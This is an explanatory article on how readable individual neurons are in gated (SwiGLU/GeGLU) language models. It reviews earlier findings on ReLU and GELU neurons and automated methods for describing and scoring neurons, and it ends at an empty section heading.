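# How readable are individual neurons in SwiGLU language models?

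## What a gated neuron computes, and what it would mean to read one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layers. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward layers) process each token on its own, and researchers call their hidden units the model's neurons. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 MLP layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons*, the write-up of a public dataset, gives the same total for the Llama 3 model of that size. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 442,368, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that collects the model's replies to "Who are you?" with one neuron's activation raised or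 lowered at a time.

Interpretability researchers try to explain trained networks in terms a person can follow. Neurons are the obvious place to start, because knowing what makes each one respond, and what its response does, would give researchers something like a parts list for the network. Much of the early work on language models used GPT-2 and OPT, in which each neuron applies a simple function to a single number. In Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and most other current models, each neuron multiplies two numbers, so the older methods and conclusions may not carry over.

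### From one reading to two

At each token the transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which is 4,096 numbers long in Llama-3.1-8B. Every layer takes a normalised copy of this vector as its input, computes an update and adds it to the stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and turns the scores into probabilities. An MLP layer computes its update by mapping its input *x* to a longer hidden vector with one set of weights, then mapping that vector back to the width of the stream with a second set, the down projection. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector.

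In GPT-2 or OPT a neuron has one input weight vector. The dot product of that vector with *x* is a single number, large when *x* points the same way. Leaving out a constant bias term, the neuron computes

$$a = f(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{contribution to the stream} = a \, w_{\text{down}}$$

where *a* is the neuron's activation and $w_{\text{down}}$ its output vector, one column of the down projection. OPT's function *f* is ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2's is GELU, a smooth version: GELU(*z*) = *z*Φ(*z*), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Swish, also known as SiLU, has nearly the same shape and the formula *z*/(1 + e^(−*z*)). These are elementwise activations, since each acts on one neuron's number with no second factor.

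A neuron's output vector is fixed after training, and only its activation changes from token to token. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", a fixed direction that the layer adds in an amount that depends on the context.

A gated neuron has a second input weight vector, and its activation is a product:

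$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{contribution to the stream} = a \, w_{\text{down}}$$

The two dot products are called the gate value and the up value, though some papers call the up value "in" or "linear input". This design is SwiGLU. GeGLU is the same except that it uses GELU instead of Swish. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examines 12 open models. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Yi models use SwiGLU, and the two Gemma models use GeGLU.

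Engineers adopted gating because it lowered the training loss. Dauphin and colleagues proposed gated linear units, with a sigmoid on the gate, for convolutional networks in 2016. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested them and several relatives in T5, a transformer that learns by filling in missing stretches of text. A gated layer needs three weight matrices where the old design needs two, so Shazeer cut the gated layers from 3,072 neurons to 2,048 to keep parameters and computation equal. The log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GeGLU, compared with 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.683 with plain Swish, the worst of the eight variants. A "bilinear" variant, which multiplies the two dot products and has no activation function, still reached 1.648, so most of the gain seems to come from the multiplication.

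Why multiplication should help is less clear. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Queiruga, in *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*, proposes one: the product gives the layer a squared term, and on function-reconstruction tasks the error of gated networks falls with the cube of the parameter count, where that of ordinary MLPs falls with the square. None of this work was about readability. It does have one consequence for it, though. At equal size a gated layer in Shazeer's setup has a third fewer neurons, and if the network has just as many things to represent, each neuron has to carry more of them. (Later designers did not all keep to the two-thirds rule. Llama-3.1-8B has 3.5 neurons per residual-stream dimension, not far below GPT-2's 4.)

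### Four sign combinations

Take a SwiGLU neuron whose gate value on some token is 2. Swish(2) is about 1.76. With an up value of 3, the activation is about 5.3, and the layer adds 5.3 times the output vector to the stream. With an up value of −3 it subtracts the same amount. Now let the gate value be −1. Swish(−1) is about −0.27, which is small but not zero, and the signs of the results flip:

| Gate value | Swish(gate value) | Up value | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
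|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 3 | 5.3 | adds the output vector |
| 2 | 1.76 | −3 | −5.3 | subtracts it |
| −1 | −0.27 | 3 | −0.8 | subtracts a little of it |
| −1 | −0.27 | −3 | 0.8 | adds a little of it |

A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector or contribute nothing. A GELU neuron can also subtract it, but only weakly, because its activation never falls below about −0.17. When its gate is open, a gated neuron can add or subtract its output vector equally strongly, so what makes it fire has to be explained for each sign of the activation. Some researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and describe them separately. The output vector also has to be read in both directions, because any token it makes more likely at one pole becomes less likely at the other.

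A SwiGLU neuron can have a large output even when its gate is closed, because the up value multiplies the Swish output. Swish never goes below about −0.28 and returns to almost zero for strongly negative gate values. In an elementwise neuron, these negative outputs are small enough to ignore, and interpretability researchers have often treated GELU and Swish as smoothed versions of ReLU. In a gated neuron, the size of the output also depends on the up value. A gate value of −5 with an up value of 3 gives −0.1, but a gate value of −1 with an up value of 20 gives −5.4, as large in magnitude as anything in the open-gate rows.

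Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for browsing gated neurons, ran OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, on about 20 million tokens and sorted each neuron's activations by the signs of its gate and up values. One neuron in the final layer has an output vector that promotes the token "again". Its gate value is positive and its up value negative on 67.7% of tokens, and in the strongest of these cases the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". When both values are positive, Gerstner and Schütze could find no pattern in the top examples, the strongest of which are on "door" and the end of "volcanoes". The neuron's behaviour is clearest when both values are negative, which happens on 17.34% of tokens. The strongest of these activations fall on words like "once", where "again" is the right next token or a plausible one, and because the product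 of two negatives is positive, the neuron slightly promotes "again". A search for the largest positive activations, the standard method for older models, would have returned the examples where both values are positive, which show no clear pattern. This neuron was hand-picked, so it does not show how common such cases are.

The labels "positive" and "negative" are partly a convention. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{down}}$ does not change what the neuron does, and their two papers describe the "again" neuron with opposite signs. There is therefore no reason to expect the positive poles of different neurons to have anything in common.

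### The vocabulary of the dispute

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several that look unrelated. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One hypothesis about why such neurons exist is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The concepts then share neurons, which works as long as few concepts are present at a time. Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition, though people often conflate the two. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on only one input, the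 average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two and the model splits its probability evenly between their two tokens, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Responding to two inputs therefore gives a lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition. The hypothesis can also hold in one part of a network and fail in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the hidden vector.

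Concepts might line up with neurons if the neurons form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from rotated ones. For example, applying ReLU to the vector (1, −1) gives (1, 0), but rotating the vector by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on the axes, training could favor putting meaningful things on them. The multiplication in a gated layer also runs coordinate by coordinate, so its hidden vector has a privileged basis too. The residual stream, roughly speaking, has none, because one could rotate it and adjust the weights around it without changing the model's output. A privileged basis gives concepts an opportunity to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they do, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note at the start of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

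Many researchers concluded that individual neurons are mostly not readable, and turned to learned dictionaries instead. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries. Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries on a layer of 512 neurons, with between 512 and 131,072 entries. The entries are often easier to label than neurons, but studying them means studying an approximation of the network.

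As of late 2026, researchers still disagree about how readable individual neurons are. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic assume that the neuron basis is polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata draws on work at the interpretability company Goodfire to argue that the field misread its early evidence and that most neurons in modern models make sense as they are.

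### Four things "readable" can mean

Researchers disagree partly because "readable" can mean different things. It may mean that a short description predicts when a neuron fires. To test this, researchers write a description and give it to a person or, more usually now, another language model that has never seen the neuron. They then compare the predictions made from the description with the neuron's real activations on new text.

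Or the researcher may mean that the output has a clear meaning, because the output vector raises or lowers a recognisable set of tokens or supplies something that later layers evidently use. This can be true even when the inputs that make the neuron fire seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention John. The gate opens only for negative activations, so the neuron promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector.

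A claim that a neuron has one job is stronger and harder to make precise. A neuron that responds to "John" has one job if the name counts as a single concept, but two if the evangelist and the software count separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, concede that the one-job label depends on what one counts as a single concept, and they prefer to sort a neuron's activity by the computations it takes part in. The number of jobs also depends on how many of the weaker activations one includes and, for a gated neuron, on whether one counts the two poles together or separately.

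Last, "readable" can mean that removing the neuron has the expected effect. Researchers set its activation to zero, or to its average, and check whether the model loses the behavior the description predicts and keeps the rest. A neuron may pass every other test and still fail this one, for instance because other neurons serve the same function.

A neuron can have one of these properties without the others, and a score for one is weak evidence about another. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits a neuron's weights into simpler parts and tests the input and output sides separately. On the input side it uses only the gate vector, because the gating activation is mostly positive and so simpler to analyse. This is a sensible simplification, but it leaves out the up value, whose sign determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its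 output vector when the gate is open.

The arithmetic alone doesn't settle whether gated neurons are as readable as neurons with elementwise activations. A gated neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and it has up to four regimes, so there is more to describe and more room for unrelated functions. But multiplying two readings also lets a neuron respond strongly only when two conditions hold together. If both readings detect the same concept, the neuron could be more selective than any ReLU unit.

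## What had been found in ReLU and GELU models

Between 2022 and early 2024, researchers studied the neurons of several models with elementwise activations, mainly Meta's OPT, which uses ReLU, and GPT-2 and EleutherAI's Pythia, which use GELU. Anthropic also trained its own models for this purpose. The researchers found thousands of neurons with an obvious meaning and far more without one. People now compare gated neurons with these results, so it matters which models the results came from and how the researchers got them.

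### Dead neurons and token detectors in OPT

A ReLU neuron's output is either zero or positive, so it is easy to tell whether the neuron fired. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) recorded only whether each neuron fired, in OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Across more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, mathematics, code, legal text and other material, many neurons never fired. These "dead" neurons made up over 70% of some layers in the 66-billion-parameter model. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

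Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mostly with words and short phrases, which are few enough that a wide layer can have a separate neuron for many of them and still have neurons left over. Later layers deal with meanings, which far outnumber the neurons. Some of the dead neurons may also respond only to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) adds that a silent neuron can become active again, but that from some point early in training the model has in effect dropped the neurons it isn't using.

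Gated models seem to have fewer dead neurons. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports more dead neurons in the early layers of OPT-6.7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but consistently few in Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and attributes this to the Swish function. The comparison depends on what counts as dead, since Swish almost never outputs exactly zero.

Voita and colleagues searched the living neurons in the first half of OPT for token detectors, which fire if and only if the current token belongs to a small group. To qualify, a neuron had to fire at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and one to five such tokens had to account for at least 95% of its firings. The largest model has 5,351 of these neurons. The tokens in a group are usually forms of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". No layer detects more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers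 mostly detect different ones, and together they cover over 10,000. Token detectors are about as clear as neurons get, but they make up only roughly 0.2% of the model's 2.4 million neurons.

Voita and colleagues then multiplied each detector's output vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives one number per vocabulary token, positive if the neuron makes the token more likely and negative if less likely. One neuron that detects forms of "school" promotes plausible next words such as "district" and most strongly suppresses forms of "school" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors suppress the tokens that activate them. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model uses these neurons to remove the current token's identity while predicting the next one. Earlier work missed this because it looked only at the tokens a neuron promotes.

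Other OPT neurons depend on a token's position and hardly at all on the text. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring the mutual information between position and firing, which is how much knowing the position helps predict whether the neuron fires. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons fire on regular bands of positions. Each neuron's bands are shifted slightly from the last one's, and together they cover the whole 2,048-token window. Larger models have no such banded neurons and encode position more loosely. It is completely clear what makes a banded neuron fire, but its effect is hard to read because its output vector doesn't seem to favor any meaningful set of tokens.

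Unlike the other OPT models, OPT-350M has no dead neurons, and its neurons don't specialise in a few tokens. It also applies LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, after each attention and MLP block, while the others apply it before. Voita and colleagues think this apparently minor difference is the reason. If they are right, findings about OPT may not carry over to a model with a different kind of MLP layer.

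### Shared and dedicated neurons in Pythia

Token detectors turn up when one starts from the neurons, but Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started from concepts and looked for the neurons that represent them. They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the activations of at most *k* neurons. With *k* = 1, the procedure finds the single neuron that best separates, say, French from other languages. They tested more than 100 properties, including programming languages, parts of speech and people's occupations, in seven Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

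In the early layers, they probed for 21 compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many single neurons distinguished the compound almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of the two words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fires on phrases as unrelated as "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those 20 would have taken it for a German neuron.

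A model can still use neurons like these by combining them. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on many other things, but these differ between neurons, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase they observed. They believe this was the first demonstration of superposition among neurons in a real language model. Short phrases suit superposition well because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so two of them never activate the same neuron at once.

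It is less certain how common superposition is in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues argue that neurons in superposition should have large input weights and strongly negative biases, and they see this pattern most clearly in the first quarter of the layers. This evidence is indirect, and it is hard to reconcile with OPT, where the early layers seem to have unused neurons that phrases could use instead of sharing. The difference could be due to model size, since the largest OPT model is nearly ten times the size of the largest Pythia model in the study, or to the models' different activation functions.

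Neurons looked more readable in the middle layers, where the probes found context neurons, which fire throughout a passage of a certain kind. One fires on French, another on documents from the US Patent Office, and one in the 1-billion-parameter model fires on the keyword "return" only when the code is in Go. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated such neurons by setting them to zero, predictions got worse in the matching context and hardly changed elsewhere. Ablating one neuron raised the average loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so a neuron in a big model can have a clear label and still have very little effect on predictions.

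Even for these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have shown that each has a single meaning. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons don't fire in code comments. A neuron may also respond to something so rare that no sample contains it. High probe scores don't rule out other meanings. One neuron separated the titles of academic papers from random other tokens with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section titles, which is a reassuringly similar category, but the high score alone didn't show that.

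### Neurons that come back when training is repeated

Suppose someone trains the same model twice from different random starting weights. If a neuron in the first copy has a twin in the second, it probably reflects something about language and isn't an accident of training. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, guessed that such neurons would also be easier to understand. They took five copies of GPT-2 medium, ran 100 million tokens through each, and correlated every neuron in copy *a* with every neuron in the other four. A neuron's score is

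$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m \in \{b,c,d,e\}} \left( \max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m} \right)$$

where $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron *i* and neuron *j* of copy *m*. The second term, $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}$, is the same thing computed after randomly mixing each layer of copy *m*, an approximate rotation. Subtracting it removes the match one would get if the neuron axes meant nothing.

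Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its score was above 0.5, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, about 1.3%. The share was about the same in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Most of these neurons had a clear meaning. The most common kind fires on one particular word or word piece. Others fire on plural nouns, on negations, on places in Canada, or when the previous token contained a comma. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron fires on the letter itself and, more weakly, on tokens that begin with it. Universal neurons are usually off and occasionally very strongly on, whereas the input to an ordinary neuron, before the activation function, roughly follows a bell curve.

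*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early, and over 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint. Ablating them raised the loss significantly.

Gurnee and colleagues took the low percentage as further evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does, but the measurement doesn't establish that much. A neuron with no counterpart in another copy may still have a clear meaning. For example, one copy may have a neuron for sports while another has separate neurons for football and tennis. The 1–5% is better read as the share of neurons that can be called clear without relying on anyone's judgement, and the share that are readable could be a good deal higher.

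### Roles recognised from the output weights

The same study sorted neurons by their effect on the prediction, without looking at what makes them fire. Like Voita and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, then measured the kurtosis and skew of the resulting distribution over the vocabulary. Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution lies far out in its tails, so it is high for a neuron that strongly affects a few tokens and has little effect on the rest. Skew shows which side the long tail is on.

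| Role | How to recognise it | Example in GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High kurtosis, positive skew | Raises the numbers 1700 to 2050, which are usually years |
| Suppression | High kurtosis, negative skew | Lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis |
| Partition | High variance across the whole vocabulary | Raises tokens that begin with a space, lowers those that don't |
| Entropy | Large weights, but almost no direct effect on any token | Flattens the whole prediction |

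Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onward, and suppression neurons abruptly take over in the last few layers. All five copies of GPT-2 medium show this pattern, and five Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters look much the same. Suppression neurons fire much more often when the next token actually is one of those they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think they fire when such a token is likely but not certain, and weaken a prediction that other neurons have made too strong.

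The entropy neuron, in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, usually makes the model's predictions less certain while keeping the order of the tokens about the same. It has some of the largest weights in the model, yet its output vector has less direct effect on the token scores than any other neuron's. Only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding come after that layer, and the neuron acts through the LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. When the neuron adds a large vector in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the token scores, the division shrinks the rest of the residual stream and the scores move closer together. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by fixing the neuron's activation at higher and higher values and comparing it with 20 random neurons. They also found a second neuron with a nearly opposite output vector that makes predictions more certain.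 In some cases, however, raising the first neuron's activation lowered the uncertainty, so the explanation is incomplete.

A last group of neurons acts on attention. An attention head can effectively switch itself off by putting all its attention on the marker at the start of the text, because that marker contributes almost nothing to the head's output. Some neurons make a particular head in the next layer attend more to the marker, and others make it attend less.

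These labels hold if a neuron mostly adds its output vector to the stream, as GELU neurons do. A gated neuron with negative skew may mostly subtract its output vector, in which case the neuron promotes the tokens that the table lists as suppressed.

### What raters made of ordinary neurons

All these searches were for clear cases. Finding out how readable a typical neuron is requires picking neurons at random, which Anthropic did twice.

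The first time, the main purpose was to test a new activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted to make neurons more readable by design, and replaced the usual function with

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

SoLU multiplies each of the layer's values by its softmax weight. The weights are positive and add up to one, and larger values get much more weight. A strong value on a single neuron is therefore mostly preserved, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same. A pattern spread over several neurons shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This should encourage the network to give each concept its own neuron. SoLU also made the models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller, but adding a LayerNorm right after it restored the performance.

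Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models, with and without SoLU, at five sizes from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). They drew 60 neurons from each model and another 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660. Some of the paper's authors rated the neurons, spending one or two minutes on each without knowing which model it came from. They usually saw about 20 passages on which the neuron fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

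In models of up to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons passed, compared with about 60% of SoLU neurons. At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60 per model, which could easily be chance. The LayerNorm alone gave about half the benefit. One rater was stricter than the other two, especially about weak activations, and passed only about 20% of the ordinary neurons.

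Elhage and colleagues doubted their own success because they suspected that superposition was returning through small activations. Softmax divides every neuron in the layer by the same number, and LayerNorm cancels any factor that the whole layer shares. A spread-out pattern that SoLU has shrunk therefore comes back at full size if nothing stronger is present. In an informal, unblinded check, one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Many more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word after the LayerNorm than before it. Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat that they had lost confidence in the rating method itself, because a neuron's strongest activations may have one clear theme when the rest do not.

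When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer ReLU model in 2023, they divided each neuron's activations into 11 equal ranges, from zero to the maximum, and drew examples from all of them. Co-author Adam Jermyn scored neurons and dictionary entries without knowing which was which. The score, out of 14, combined his confidence in the explanation, how well it fitted the activations and the promoted tokens, and how specific it was. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median dictionary entry scored 12.

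This result did a lot to turn researchers away from neurons, but it is weaker than it sounds. One rater made all 412 judgements, which covered 162 neurons and dictionary entries together. The model is also tiny, so we would expect crowding. A median of 0 is also consistent with the earlier 35%, because if a third of neurons are readable and the rest score 0, the median is still 0.

Bricken and colleagues also gave up on redesigning the network. They had trained models so sparse that only one neuron fired at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

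### The view in 2023

By the end of 2023, the usual view was that some neurons have a clear meaning and most do not. Early attempts to use one language model to explain GPT-2's neurons supported this view. Researchers expected the clear neurons to be mainly detectors for single words, context neurons in the middle layers, and neurons near the end that raise or lower a recognizable set of tokens. Cammarata and others interpreted the same evidence more favorably in 2026, but in 2023 few people were arguing that neurons were a good unit for interpreting models. None of these studies had examined a gated model, although Meta had released the first Llama, which has SwiGLU layers, in February 2023.

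## Describing what makes a gated neuron fire, and scoring the description

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, had an expert describe 100 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model, by hand. It took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, describing all 458,752 neurons once would take almost 14 years of full-time work, so researchers give most of the job to other language models. The procedure has five steps:

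1. Run the model on a large collection of text, the corpus, and record each neuron's activation at every token.
2. For each neuron, keep the passages with the strongest activations.
3. Sort these passages by sign, so that the ones where the neuron adds its output vector are separate from the ones where it subtracts it.
4. Show some of the passages, with the tokens that fired the neuron marked, to a person or a language model (the explainer), who writes a short description.
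5. Give only the description to another model, ask it to predict when the neuron fires on passages the explainer never saw, and compare the predictions with the real activations.

A ReLU neuron doesn't need the third step. In the second and fifth steps, researchers have to decide how strong an activation must be to count and what other text to mix in with the neuron's own passages. Published scores for similar neurons range from almost useless to very good, and these two decisions seem to account for much of the difference.

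### Four piles of passages

Sorting activations by sign produces two groups, each of which mixes two sign combinations. A positive activation can come from two positive values or from two negative ones, and the second kind is usually weaker. If a researcher keeps only the strongest positive activations, the list may contain only cases with two positive values.

This would happen with the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B. The neuron is easiest to read when both values are negative, but its activation then never exceeds 1.58, whereas it reaches 3.48 when both are positive.

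GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze's browsing tool, shows the four sign combinations separately. A neuron's page shows how often each combination occurred in the 20 million tokens. It also gives the highest, lowest and average gate value, Swish output, up value and activation within each combination. Under each of these numbers are the 16 passages with the most extreme values. Each passage ends two tokens after the token in question, so the reader can see what came next.

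The "again" neuron's gate and up values have different signs on more than two thirds of tokens, and the up value is positive on only about 15%. The neuron's gate and up vectors are similar to each other, and both point roughly away from the direction for "again", so Gerstner and Schütze had expected the signs to match on most tokens, which would make the activation mostly positive.

The activation data cover every neuron in the model and took five days to compute on one GPU. The website has pages for only a few neurons, because nobody could look at all of them. Writing four descriptions for each neuron would also take a lot of work, and many would cover activations too weak to matter. Even automated pipelines that separate the signs usually describe only the two poles. This is a reasonable way to save work, but it can miss neurons like this one.

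A pole can also contain passages of several kinds. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats a neuron's strongest passages as a mixture of *K* groups, each with its own concept, and has several language-model agents write a separate description for each group. This should give more precise descriptions than a single sentence covering everything. It also makes a good score easier to get, since enough descriptions will together fit almost any set of passages.

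### Scoring by simulation

The score that most later work builds on comes from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 in two roles. As the explainer, it read passages with their activations and wrote a description. As the simulator, it saw only the description and some new text, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

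$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

where $s_t$ is the simulated activation at token *t*, $a_t$ the real one, and $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ their averages. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and 0 means that the description is no help. The test text usually combines passages on which the neuron fires strongly with random ones.

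OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. Most were poor. The average score was 0.151, according to Choi and colleagues, and a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. This was one reason why researchers gave up on neurons. (Cammarata, who had the initial idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, later wrote the 2026 essay arguing that they are already clean.)

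A low average score can come from neurons that are hard to describe or from poor descriptions. OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Larger explainer models also got higher scores, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. But training the explained model with a different activation function raised scores too, so some of the difficulty came from the network itself.

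*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two harder tests to the same GPT-2 XL descriptions. The first checked whether a neuron fires on all the text that refers to its supposed concept and on nothing else. The second checked whether changing the neuron's activation changes what the model does with the concept. Even the descriptions that GPT-4 scored as most confident had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little causal effect.

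A high simulation score can also mislead, because the test penalizes descriptions that are too broad less than ones that are too narrow. A July 2024 post from EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the unit is described only as firing on "stop", a simulator will predict a strong activation at every "stop". That prediction is always right in the passages where the unit fires most strongly, and random text contains few other uses of the word, so the score stays high. The problem was known from the start. A member of the OpenAI team had found a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2 and noticed that GPT-4's descriptions tended to be too broad.

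### Two descriptions for every neuron in Llama

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce applied this method to every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a gated model, with one description for each pole. Their corpus combined a million chatbot conversations with 10 billion tokens of web text. They used one part of it to write descriptions, another to choose between them and a third for the final test.

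The two poles of a neuron are often related. One neuron fires negatively on Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and positively on passages that mention the eastern Sierra and beers from the East Coast. A single description such as "regions of the United States" would fit both sets of passages but would omit that the neuron has opposite effects in them.

Choi and colleagues used a finetuned GPT-4o-mini to write 25 candidate descriptions for each pole, and kept the highest-scoring one. Scores could differ widely between candidates. Of five sampled for the positive pole of a neuron in the last layer, the best described it as firing on word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. The next best, which mentioned capital letters, scored 0.28, and another scored 0.01, so a researcher who sampled only one candidate could easily have called this neuron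 unreadable.

Choi and colleagues finetuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the activation at each token, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10, because scoring so many candidates with a large simulator would have cost too much. They scored each description on 25 held-out passages, the 20 with the strongest activations at that pole and 5 chosen at random. The whole project cost about $21,000, or under five cents a neuron.

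On the 100 neurons that the human expert also described, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's averaged 0.55. The finetuned simulator was trained on automated descriptions and may have scored their style more highly, so Choi and colleagues repeated the test with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using Bills and colleagues' prompting method. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons with the first simulator and for 65 with the second. Both comparisons favored the automated descriptions, because each was the best of 25 attempts, while the expert tried about three per neuron. The automated method probably did about as well as a person who has a few minutes for each neuron.

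The averages of 0.61 and 0.38 are far above the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, but they don't show that gated neurons are easier to read than GELU neurons. Choi and colleagues used a different corpus, a different explainer and many more candidates, and they list the subject model as one of several possible reasons for the gap.

Comparing layers within Llama is more informative, because the method is the same throughout. The average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again. In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, the distribution of scores has two peaks, which an overall average doesn't show. These layers seem to contain one group of neurons that the descriptions fit well and another that they fit badly.

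Because 20 of the 25 test passages are among those that activate the neuron most strongly, the score depends little on weaker activations. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they encountered the problem when they used the descriptions to investigate the model's mistakes. Neurons labelled as being about the Bible were active on unrelated text.

### A test across the whole range of activations

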